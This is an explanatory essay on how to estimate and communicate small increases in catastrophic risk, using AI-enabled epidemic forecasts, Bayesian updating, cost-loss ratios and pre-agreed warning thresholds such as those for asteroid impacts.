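# How to report small increases in catastrophic risk when no outcome can prove the warning right

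## Why a sound warning about a rare catastrophe usually looks wrong

A warning about a rare catastrophe is a claim that a disaster has become more likely, though it is still unlikely. Seismologists issue such warnings after a run of small earthquakes, health agencies after the first cases of an unfamiliar infection, and evaluators of AI systems after finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. Because the disaster is still unlikely, it usually doesn't happen, even when the warning is accurate. People who judge the warning only by whether the disaster happened will usually conclude that it was wrong.

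Take an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. Suppose the chance of one in any given year is 0.3%, and that a new development raises it to 1.5%. (Both figures are median expert answers from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, where the development was an AI system matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.)

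The 0.3% is the *baseline*, the probability of the catastrophe before the new development, or without the system under assessment. The *absolute risk* is the probability itself over a stated period, here 1.5% a year. The *marginal increase* is the new probability minus the baseline, here 1.2 percentage points. The *relative risk* is the new probability divided by the baseline, here five; seismologists call this ratio probability gain. All of these depend on the *window*, the period that the probability covers. If the window is ten years instead of one and the yearly risk stays constant, the same development raises the risk from about 3% to about 14%, a marginal increase of 11 points and a relative risk of 4.7.

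A *false alarm* is a warning after which the event did not happen within the window, whether or not the stated probability was right. A *missed event* is a catastrophe that came without a warning. Both ideas are standard in weather forecasting. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), sorts yes-or-no forecasts into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives.

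Someone has to convert a 1.5% risk estimate into a yes-or-no forecast before it can be counted as a hit, a miss or a false alarm. Suppose listeners treat it as a "yes", and imagine 1,000 years in which the annual risk really is 1.5% and a warning is in force every year. About 15 of the warnings will be hits and 985 will be false alarms. A forecaster who never gave a warning would be right in those 985 years. JWGFVR cautions against using the plain percentage of correct forecasts because, when an event is rare, the days without one dominate the score. The group also accepts that a forecaster may be right to raise many false alarms where a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at airports.

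### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. How much should that count against the higher estimate?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, sets out the standard rule. Evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. So the thing to compare is the probability of ten quiet years under each figure. If the risk stays constant and the years are independent, that is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, at the lower figure and 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%, at the higher. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 1.13. The same comparison works for other outcomes:

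| Observation | Probability at 0.3% a year | Probability at 1.5% a year | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 99.7% | 98.5% | Lower figure, 1.01 to 1 |
| Ten quiet years | 97.0% | 86.0% | Lower figure, 1.13 to 1 |
| An epidemic in a given year | 0.3% | 1.5% | Higher figure, 5 to 1 |
| Ten years, exactly one with an epidemic | 2.9% | 13.1% | Higher figure, 4.5 to 1 |

An observer who began undecided, giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right, should put the higher figure at 47% after the quiet decade. That is a very small change for ten years of waiting. One epidemic would take the same observer from 50% to 83%, which is a large change and still leaves a one in six chance that the lower figure was right all along. A sceptic who began by giving the higher figure a 10% chance would go down to 9% after the quiet decade, or up to 36% after the epidemic. That sceptic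 could watch the epidemic happen, reason impeccably, and go on thinking that the warner was probably wrong. (Quiet years do add up, but it would take about 133 of them to count as heavily as one epidemic.)

A year without a catastrophe can still count against a warning, and how much it counts depends on the probability the warner gave. If the warner had put the risk at 95% for the coming year, a single quiet year would favour the forecaster who said 0.3% by about 20 to 1, and listeners would be right to lose confidence in the warner.

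Someone who made up the 1.5% would have the same record after ten years as someone who derived it with care. A quiet decade barely counts against either of them, and both can say "I only said it was possible." It is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a small probability, but it is also no reason to accept one.

### Four ways vindication fails

A person who warns of a rare catastrophe may never be proved right. The catastrophe may not happen, or precautions may prevent it. If it does happen, one event cannot confirm a probability, and there may be nobody left to check the warning.

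Most accurate warnings about a rare catastrophe are not followed by one. If the risk of an epidemic is 1.5% a year, no epidemic will follow 98.5% of accurate one-year warnings. Even over 46 years, if the risk stays at 1.5% a year, the chance of seeing an epidemic is only about even.

Precautions can also prevent the disaster that would have shown the warning was right. In *The Prophet’s Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes the problem: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." Governments responded to the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut ozone-depleting substances. Tabarrok counts the treaty among the reasons the predicted disaster did not happen, but one of his critics had cited the warnings as a case of exaggeration.

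The paradox is real, but when probabilities are small, the warner can claim less credit than the ozone case suggests. Suppose precautions bring the yearly risk of an epidemic back from 1.5% to 0.3%. About 97 out of 100 decades will then be quiet, but about 86 would have been quiet without precautions. The precautions account for the other 11, and nobody living through a quiet decade can tell which kind it is. So in any particular quiet decade, a critic who says "it would never have happened anyway" is probably right, and a warner who replies "it didn't happen because you listened to me" is probably wrong, even if the precautions were well worth taking.

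If the epidemic does come, it favours the higher figure by 5 to 1, for the reasons above, which is well short of proof. The warner may even look worse. Collins and Mandel (2019) tested how people judge a financial adviser's forecasts in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They classed a forecast of a 20% chance that a stock would rise as inaccurate if the stock rose, because the adviser had given the other outcome a higher probability. By that convention, a 1.5% warning is inaccurate if an epidemic follows. Listeners who treat the warning as a yes-or-no prediction will call it a false alarm if they heard "yes" and nothing happens, or a mistake if they heard "no" and an epidemic comes.

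Even after an epidemic occurs, whether it was human-caused, as in the running example, can stay in dispute for years. An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) worked for more than three years on the origins of COVID-19. When the group reported, WHO (2025) still kept every hypothesis open, including spread from animals and a laboratory leak. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members later wrote in Nature's *COVID’s origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though not conclusively.

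The H1N1 influenza of 1977 is a better candidate for a past human-caused epidemic. The subtype died out in 1957 and returned twenty years later with genes almost identical to those of strains from 1950, as if it had been kept in storage. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely explanation, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak outright to an accidental release. But estimates of the death toll vary widely, so anyone applying a threshold such as 100,000 deaths first has to decide which estimate to trust.

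Doubt about an epidemic's cause makes it much weaker evidence of a higher human-caused risk. Suppose, for illustration, that natural epidemics of the same size start in 2% of years. The yearly chance of an epidemic from either cause is then about 2.3% if the human-caused risk is 0.3%, and about 3.5% if it is 1.5%. An epidemic of wholly unknown origin therefore favours the 1.5% figure by about 1.5 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for an epidemic confirmed to be human-caused.

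The last possibility, that nobody is left to judge the warning, would require extinction or something very close to it. It does not apply to the epidemic in the example, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or even many millions, leaves plenty of survivors to argue about who predicted it.

Philosophers disagree about what people can learn about the risk of extinction from having survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that would have left nobody to observe them. They argue that this shadow distorts the historical record, and that people should put no confidence in estimates drawn from that record of the probability of events certain to extinguish humanity. In the usual analogy, someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes and catches only long fish learns little or nothing about how many short fish are in the pond.

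Thomas rejects the analogy. What an angler can infer from the catch depends on what else the angler knows. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that the pond holds no small fish. Thomas argues that life's long survival is similarly evidence that fatal events are rare, much as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. Thomas thinks this holds even though nobody could have been around to observe the alternative.

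If Thomas is right, which seems the more natural reading of the rule about evidence, ten more years of survival count against an extinction warning just as much as ten quiet years count against an epidemic warning. With the same two figures, the ratio is 1.13 to 1 against the warning. An extinction would favor the warning by 5 to 1, but nobody would be alive to observe it, so the outcome can only ever supply evidence against the warner. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the outcome supplies no usable evidence at all. On either view the outcome can't vindicate the warner, so support for an extinction warning has to come from something other than extinction.

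"Never vindicated" is therefore literally true of extinction but an exaggeration for epidemics. Two confirmed human-caused epidemics in separate years would favour the higher figure by about 25 to 1, before counting the surrounding years without one. Most people would call that vindication, though it is unlikely to happen during anyone's career.

### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

The writer Kat Woods turned the problem into a fable, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. A boy cries that there's a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing, and decide he is an alarmist: "He said there was a wolf and there was not." The next day he hears rustling in the bushes and gives the same warning. Only some of the villagers come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats everyone.

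The villagers' reasoning would have been sound if the boy had said what they thought he said. If he had claimed to be 95% sure of a wolf, one day without a wolf would favour the estimate of a sceptic who put the chance at 0.1% over his by 20 to 1. But he claimed only 5%, so a day without a wolf favours the sceptic's estimate by only 1.05 to 1.

If people hear "wolf" when someone says "5% chance of wolf", the number itself may be part of the reason. According to earlier research that Collins and Mandel review, even low numerical probabilities tend to draw the listener's attention to the event happening, whereas a word like "unlikely" draws it to the event not happening. Psychologists have also documented people mistaking a statement of uncertainty for a definite one. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021),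 though their evidence is mostly about charts and maps.

Woods says the villagers died because they "did not think probabilistically". That's probably too hard on villagers. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers, with little or no formal mathematics, chose crops and then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices steadily improved.

The boy's cry was also ambiguous. One commenter on the parable distinguishes a boy who reports a 5% chance every day from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. Anyone who panics at the daily report has misunderstood it, but people who learn to ignore the shouting are treating it as everyone treats an oversensitive car alarm. Woods's boy gives a number, like the first boy, but he shouts it in a way that brings people running, so the villagers have to guess whether he is giving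 them a forecast or an instruction.

In an earlier version of the story, the probability rose each day. Woods changed it after another commenter pointed out that readers might conclude that only the higher numbers deserved attention. With a constant 5%, the villagers face the same risk on the third day as on the first. The wolf also comes sooner than it usually would at those odds. The villagers would have about an even chance of turning out 13 times and finding nothing, which would strain their patience more than two wasted trips.

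Those two trips gave the villagers almost no reason to stay at home on the third day, because together the trips had shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.1. It is harder to say whether the villagers had good reason to come out on the first day. The boy never explained why the chance was 5% and not 0.1%, and the villagers could not have worked that out from two days without a wolf.

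## Estimating how far the risk has risen

To be convincing, a person warning of a increased risk has to explain where the probability came from. With AI systems, the starting point is usually a test result, such as the share of laboratory problems a model can solve. That result measures only ability, so to estimate the risk, someone has to judge how many people would misuse the ability, how often they would try, and what would still stop them. Some researchers ask experts to make all those judgements at once and give a single probability. Others break the route to disaster into steps and estimate each one.

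### Asking experts for the whole probability

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) got the 0.3% and 1.5% in the running example by asking people directly. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely the epidemic in that example was in 2028, and then how the answer would change in each of thirteen scenarios where tests in early 2026 showed that language models had gained a particular ability. The 1.5% is the experts' median for the scenario in which a model matched the best of five teams on the troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test. FRI describes the generalists' answers as similar.

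There may be no expert who expected a fivefold increase, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The rise of 1.2 points also isn't the effect of virology skill alone. A model that could pass the test by early 2026 would probably be good at many other things, and an expert would have raised the forecast because of those abilities too. Some of the other abilities raised the median by about as much, so adding the increases together would count the same progress several times.

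FRI also asked about precautions. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and guarded them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. So the experts thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

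The median was 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza and 1.5% if a model did well on a test, although the first scenario is surely more alarming. The gap may just be noise, which is a good reason not to rely on differences of a quarter of a percentage point.

Medians also hide a great deal of disagreement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later FRI survey of 77 people: 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey asked about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. But the upper quartile, 1%, was 200 times the lower quartile, 0.005%.

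That second 0.3% fits poorly with the 1.5%. Most participants in the original study thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, months before the later survey. If matching the virologists raised the risk as much as the experts had said it would, and the new respondents knew that o3 had done it, their median should have been nearer 1.5%.

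They were different people, and some may not have heard the news. A pass also probably meant less than the experts had supposed. People who expect a feat in the 2030s tend to imagine a 2030s model performing it, with all the other abilities such a model would have. The 1.5% is best read as what experts thought a pass would mean before they had seen one.

### Multiplying along the causal chain

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk step by step in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrowing from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They choose a scenario and first estimate, for a world without AI, how many people or groups would attempt it, how many attempts each would make in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt would do.

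Then they bring in the test results. For each factor, they pick a relevant benchmark and ask experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest one a model could solve. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then samples repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

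Luca Righetti has applied similar reasoning to bioterrorism. In one case described by Murray and colleagues, he starts with a hypothetical test result in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He then estimates how much more likely that makes an epidemic started by a lone attacker. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Righetti uses historical studies, expert judgement and forecasting to get from the test result to the probability.

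Invented numbers, chosen to reproduce the running example, make the arithmetic easier to follow:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per person per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that an attempt produces the virus | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the virus then kills more than 100,000 | 12% | 12% |
| Yearly risk of such an epidemic | 0.3% | 1.5% |

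If twenty people each try once every twenty years, they make an average of one attempt a year. Multiplying that by the 2.5% chance of producing the virus and by 12% gives the yearly risk of 0.3%. Raising the chance of producing the virus by ten points, to 12.5%, raises the yearly risk to 1.5%.

The relative risk here is 12.5% divided by 2.5%, or 5, so an evaluator can estimate it without knowing the number of would-be attackers. It depends heavily on the success rate without AI. If that rate were 20%, the same ten-point increase would multiply the risk by only 1.5.

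By contrast, the marginal increase is 1.2 points whatever the starting success rate, but it falls to 0.12 points if there are two would-be attackers instead of twenty. Laboratory skill is much easier to measure than the number of people who want to start an epidemic, so an evaluator will usually have better grounds for saying "five times" than "1.2 points".

Multiplying can also overstate how much one ability matters. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a future trial in which 5% of novices completed three core laboratory tasks using the internet alone, and 25% did so with language models as well. The success rate was five times higher with language models, but the median forecast of the epidemic risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

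That makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk, which also includes laboratory accidents and attackers who would already have the skills. If a third of the 0.3% grows in proportion to novices' success rate and the rest stays constant, a fivefold rise in that rate gives a risk of 0.7%, as the respondents said. A tenfold rise, with half the novices succeeding, should give 1.2%, and the respondents' median for that case was 1.3%.

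The inputs still come mostly from judgement. Murray and colleagues tested one cybersecurity reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent for review, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and cybersecurity has far more incidents to learn from than bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its attack scenarios. The researchers could not find enough experts for the others, so they used language models to simulate the panel. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers' success with and without AI.

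### Risk compared with what?

The invented table compares a world with AI to a world without it. A developer could instead compare a new model with its own previous model, or with rival models that people can already use. (FRI's 0.3% is different again. It is a forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached, so it already includes whatever AI progress the experts expected.)

It makes sense to consider rivals, because an openly released model adds very little risk if it only provides what people can already get easily elsewhere, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers referred to such comparisons in their safety policies as of October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed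 it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI first judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that it stayed more protective than the rival.

This becomes a problem when everyone does it repeatedly. Suppose the risk without AI is 0.3% and three developers take turns releasing models. The total risk depends only on the most capable model available, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to it.

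| Release | Total yearly risk | Added over the best model already available | Added over the developer's own previous model | Added over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4% | 0.1 points | – | 0.1 points |
| 4th | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 8th | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 12th | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

No release adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available, but after twelve releases the risk is five times what it was. If the developers had agreed to warn the public whenever a model added more than 0.2 points to the risk from rivals' models, they would never have issued a warning. If they had applied the same limit to the increase over their own previous models, they would have warned at every release from the fourth onwards, and the wording would have been the same when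 the risk was 0.7% as when it was 1.5%.

The 0.1-point increase is still a correct estimate of how much the twelfth model added to the risk. If the last developer had withheld that model, the risk would have been 1.4% instead of 1.5%, so withholding it would have achieved little. But a health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs the total risk, 1.5%, and a citizen who asks how much more dangerous AI has made the world needs the total increase, 1.2 points.

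The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this build-up a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they are using, since their policies are inconsistent about it. Williams and colleagues mention a stricter rule used by European transport regulators, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because this rule permits no increase in risk, small increases can't accumulate.

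The table also favors the developers, because it assumes that a model no better than its rivals adds no risk. For misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. The assumption is even weaker for accidents, because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

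Whether the rival's model will stay available also matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, whereas nobody can effectively recall a model once its weights are public. A closed model that might be withdrawn next month is therefore a weak justification for a permanent open release.

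### Numbers without a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers, at least where they concern human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is a *reference class*, a set of similar past events, such as the accidents in a car insurer's records. Another is a theory that lets the forecaster deduce the probability. A forecaster with neither can only offer a personal judgement.

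Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and we have no theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroids, where scientists can estimate how often huge impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median for the forecasting specialists was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can tell from forecasters' past scores who is right about events this rare. Their underlying worry is about legitimacy, because a government that restricts open models burdens people and owes them a justification based on more than someone's hunch.

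A decision still needs some estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down. A government that ignores a 1.5% risk because it distrusts the figure acts as it would if the figure were close to zero. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is itself a judgement about how the probability of extinction would change.

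I think this reply succeeds against anyone who hopes to do without estimates, but it does nothing to make a particular estimate trustworthy.

 A person who has to use some number can still pick a bad one.

The risk of a human-caused epidemic is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because forecasters have a little of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts a rough ceiling on the risk. If the yearly risk were above about 6%, there would be less than a 5% chance of going fifty years without a human-caused epidemic. But fifty years without one can't show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, for the same reason that ten can't. Capable AI also existed in hardly any of those years.

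The causal chain partly substitutes for a theory, and researchers can measure its laboratory link. After a trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help, the median risk forecast among the people FRI resurveyed fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, which may partly reflect herding, since they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result.

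No such trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic or how far their virus would spread. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the research on the whole question as young and often speculative. The objection therefore weakens estimates of absolute risk more than estimates of relative risk. If two of FRI's later respondents, one at the lower quartile of 0.005% and one at the upper quartile of 1%, both accept that a new model makes an epidemic five times as likely, the risk rises by 0.02 percentage points for the first and by 4 percentage points for the second.

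## Deciding whether the increase justifies a warning

An evaluator who believes the yearly risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5% still has to decide whether to tell anyone. A warning only does good if it changes what somebody does, so the decision depends on who would hear it and what they could do.

### When a precaution pays

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding whether a risk justifies a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L from an event with probability p. Taking the precaution always costs C, while going without it costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is more than C, which means that p is more than the *cost-loss ratio*, C/L.

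Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out the ratio for the original fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering a shout costs $60. If a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, staying at home risks $600. The cost is 10% of the possible loss, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his shouts might then be false alarms.

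Katja Grace makes the same point on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. With 99 false alarms and one real one, the hundred responses together are exactly as bad as losing the flock.

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which can change the threshold a lot. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, estimate that evacuating the area around Vesuvius for three months would cost about €8,000 per person, and they value a life saved at €800,000 or more. Dividing the cost by the value of a life gives a threshold of 1%. But an eruption would kill only some of the people who stayed, and some people would fail to leave in time, so the evacuation would save only about one resident in ten, which raises the threshold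 to 10%.

### When a rise changes the decision

Three hypothetical countries would each lose $10 billion in a human-caused epidemic. Each can buy complete protection for a year, but at a different price.

| Yearly cost of protection | Cost-loss ratio | Average yearly gain from buying it at 0.3% | Average yearly gain from buying it at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | $20 million | $140 million |
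| $100 million | 1% | –$70 million | $50 million |
| $1 billion | 10% | –$970 million | –$850 million |

The rise changes the right decision only for the country with a cost-loss ratio of 1%. The country at 0.1% should already have bought protection, and the country at 10% still shouldn't buy it. For an all-or-nothing precaution, a rise in risk matters only to people whose ratio lies between the old probability and the new one.

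People facing the same danger can easily fall on different sides of that line. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, a 2023 study of the volcanic field under Auckland, gives four thresholds for evacuating, depending on how long people would be away and how much a life is worth:

| Value of a life | One month away | Three months away |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28% | 0.83% |
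| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68% | 2.05% |

If the chance of a volcanic impact rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, an official using the 0.28% threshold would already have evacuated people, and one using 2.05% would still be waiting. The rise would change the decision only at the two thresholds in between.

A ratio can be compared with a probability only if both cover the same period. If the $1 billion bought thirty years of protection instead of one, the third country should compare its 10% with the chance of at least one epidemic in thirty years. That chance is about 9% at the lower yearly risk and 36% at the higher, so the rise would change its decision after all.

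The probability should also cover everything the precaution protects against. A stockpile of masks is useful in a natural epidemic too. If natural epidemics of the same size start in 2% of years, as in the earlier illustration, the relevant probability rises from about 2.3% to 3.5%. A country with a ratio of 1% should therefore have bought the masks even before the increase.

Many precautions can be scaled up or down, though. Suppose a country can spend any amount on laboratory safety and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and every extra $10 million halves its expected loss from a human-caused epidemic. It should keep spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar on average. If an epidemic would cost $10 billion, the country should spend about $11 million a year if the initial risk is 0.3%, and about $34 million if it is 1.5%. Even a rise from 0.3% to 0.4% would justify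 another $4 million.

With precautions like these, every increase in risk matters a little, even if the risk doesn't reach a threshold. In this example the extra spending depends only on the relative risk, so a rise from 0.6% to 3% would add the same $23 million as a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### One warning for many audiences

If an evaluator told all three countries in the first table to act, the advice would be right for one, overdue for another and very expensive for the third. Staying silent would be wrong for the country in the middle. Reducing a probability to "act" or "don't act" means guessing the listeners' cost-loss ratios, and no single guess fits all three countries.

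Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should publish only probabilities unless they are prepared to state and defend such guesses. With the probabilities, listeners can do the comparison themselves. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reviews earlier studies that found people can make better decisions with numerical risks than with only a best guess of the outcome, although they still fall short of the best possible decisions. In the running example, a best guess would be useless because it would be "no epidemic" whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

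A small increase can therefore justify a warning even if most of the audience should do nothing about it. The evaluator needs a reason to think that some listeners have ratios between the old and new figures, or can adjust how much they spend. Those listeners need both figures. The old figure also matters to anyone with a ratio of 0.1% who has not yet acted, because it was already high enough to justify acting.

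Some useful responses cost little. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that while an eruption is still unlikely, officials could put emergency services on alert or arrange extra transport, long before they would consider evacuating anyone. They also recommend a lower evacuation threshold for frail people, because they are more likely to die if they stay.

### The cost of lost credibility

So far we have counted the wasted precaution as the only harm from a false alarm. A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, in which case a forecaster might do better to warn less often.

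Roulston and Smith built a model of this. A forecaster warns whenever the probability is above some threshold, p_w. A fraction q of users respond, where

q = p_w^λ

and λ measures how badly users tolerate false alarms. If λ is zero, everybody always responds. If it is higher, a low threshold produces so many false alarms that few people respond. When a warning is in force, the average cost is qC for those who take the precaution plus (1 – q)pL for those who don't. The forecaster looks for the threshold that makes the average cost over all days, with and without warnings, as low as possible.

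Suppose every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and λ is 1. Writing c for the cost-loss ratio, the best threshold is

p_w = [2c + √(4c² – 6c + 3)] / 3

which is about 58% when c is small. This is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather, even though the cost-loss ratio for severe weather is often low.

In a milder case, the cost-loss ratio is 1% and λ is 0.2. If the forecaster follows the basic rule and warns at 1%, only 40% of users respond, and the average cost is 0.30 times L. The best threshold is about 30%, which raises the response rate to 79% and halves the average cost to 0.15 times L. The forecaster then gives no warning on many days when a precaution would have been worthwhile, but more people respond when the danger is greatest.

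That is a reason to hold back, but a weak one for rare catastrophes. It depends on the forecaster often having a high probability to report, and a warner whose estimates never go above 1.5% would never warn under a 30% threshold. Roulston and Smith find that choosing the best threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5% when high probabilities are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms.

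An evaluator who also covers more likely dangers, such as cyberattacks, has more reason to save credibility for them. But the formula for q is still an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship between warnings and responses is poorly understood.

Grace suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they think they can raise the alarm only once and must save it for a danger nobody could deny. But a catastrophe may come without any such final sign, so people who wait for one can easily fail to warn of the catastrophe at all.

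### Discretion or a fixed trigger

Evaluators who decide case by case whether to warn can use everything they know, including evidence that nobody anticipated. But false alarms and missed warnings affect them differently than they affect the public. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a volcanologist may prefer to wait, because no scientist wants the blame for a false alarm. If the chance of a deadly eruption is 5%, the scientist may consider the evidence weak, and has a 95% chance of avoiding blame by staying silent. Someone living on the slope may find the same risk intolerable.

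One option is to agree beforehand on the level of risk that will trigger a warning. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies, did this for asteroids. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) requires the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue a warning if an asteroid more than ten metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The group chose 1% because it was a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and because governments and individuals can understand the figure.

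Other actions have their own thresholds. Planning on the ground starts at a 10% chance of impact, when astronomers can work out which places are at risk. Planning for a space mission starts at 1%, for objects more than 50 metres across that might hit within 50 years, because such missions take a long time to prepare.

In January 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 became the first to meet the criteria for a warning, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) began preparing its notice once three orbit-computing centres agreed that the chance of impact was above 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3%, cited the network's 1% threshold, and said the figure was more likely to drop back below 1% than to keep rising.

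IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* records that the members also agreed to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10% or fell below 1%. It peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025), with the chance down to 0.004%.

The January warning followed a seven-year-old rule, so anyone who thought it alarmist had to object to the rule itself. The astronomers hadn't chosen the threshold to suit this asteroid, and they had explained in advance why a false alarm was likely. Marzocchi and Woo similarly argue that if officials evacuate people near a volcano and it doesn't erupt, rules written beforehand give a later inquiry a record of how the officials decided.

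A trigger also makes silence harder to excuse. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to judge a model's risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Setting the limit before the risk is known removes that option. The limit can apply to the increase itself, for example by stating how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given harm.

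Other hazards have fixed triggers too, such as the earthquake magnitude that prompts an advisory in Japan and the thresholds in models of debt crises. Asteroids are an unusually easy case, because several centres can calculate the same probability from the same observations, and more observations soon show whether the asteroid will hit. An evaluator who warns of a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic can't expect new evidence to rule one out within a month.

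### How triggers fail

If the trigger is a yearly risk of 1%, the risk can triple from 0.3% to 0.9% without requiring a warning. A trigger based on the size of the latest increase has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of twelve model releases. Measuring from a fixed starting point would solve this. A rule to warn when the risk reached twice its original 0.3% would have applied at the third release, even though each increase was small.

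Marzocchi and Woo compare volcanoes where the probability of an eruption climbs gradually with others where it shoots up a few days before the eruption. The same warning threshold gives people much less time to leave when the probability rises suddenly. If a precaution takes months, as making vaccines does, the threshold has to be low enough to leave that much time.

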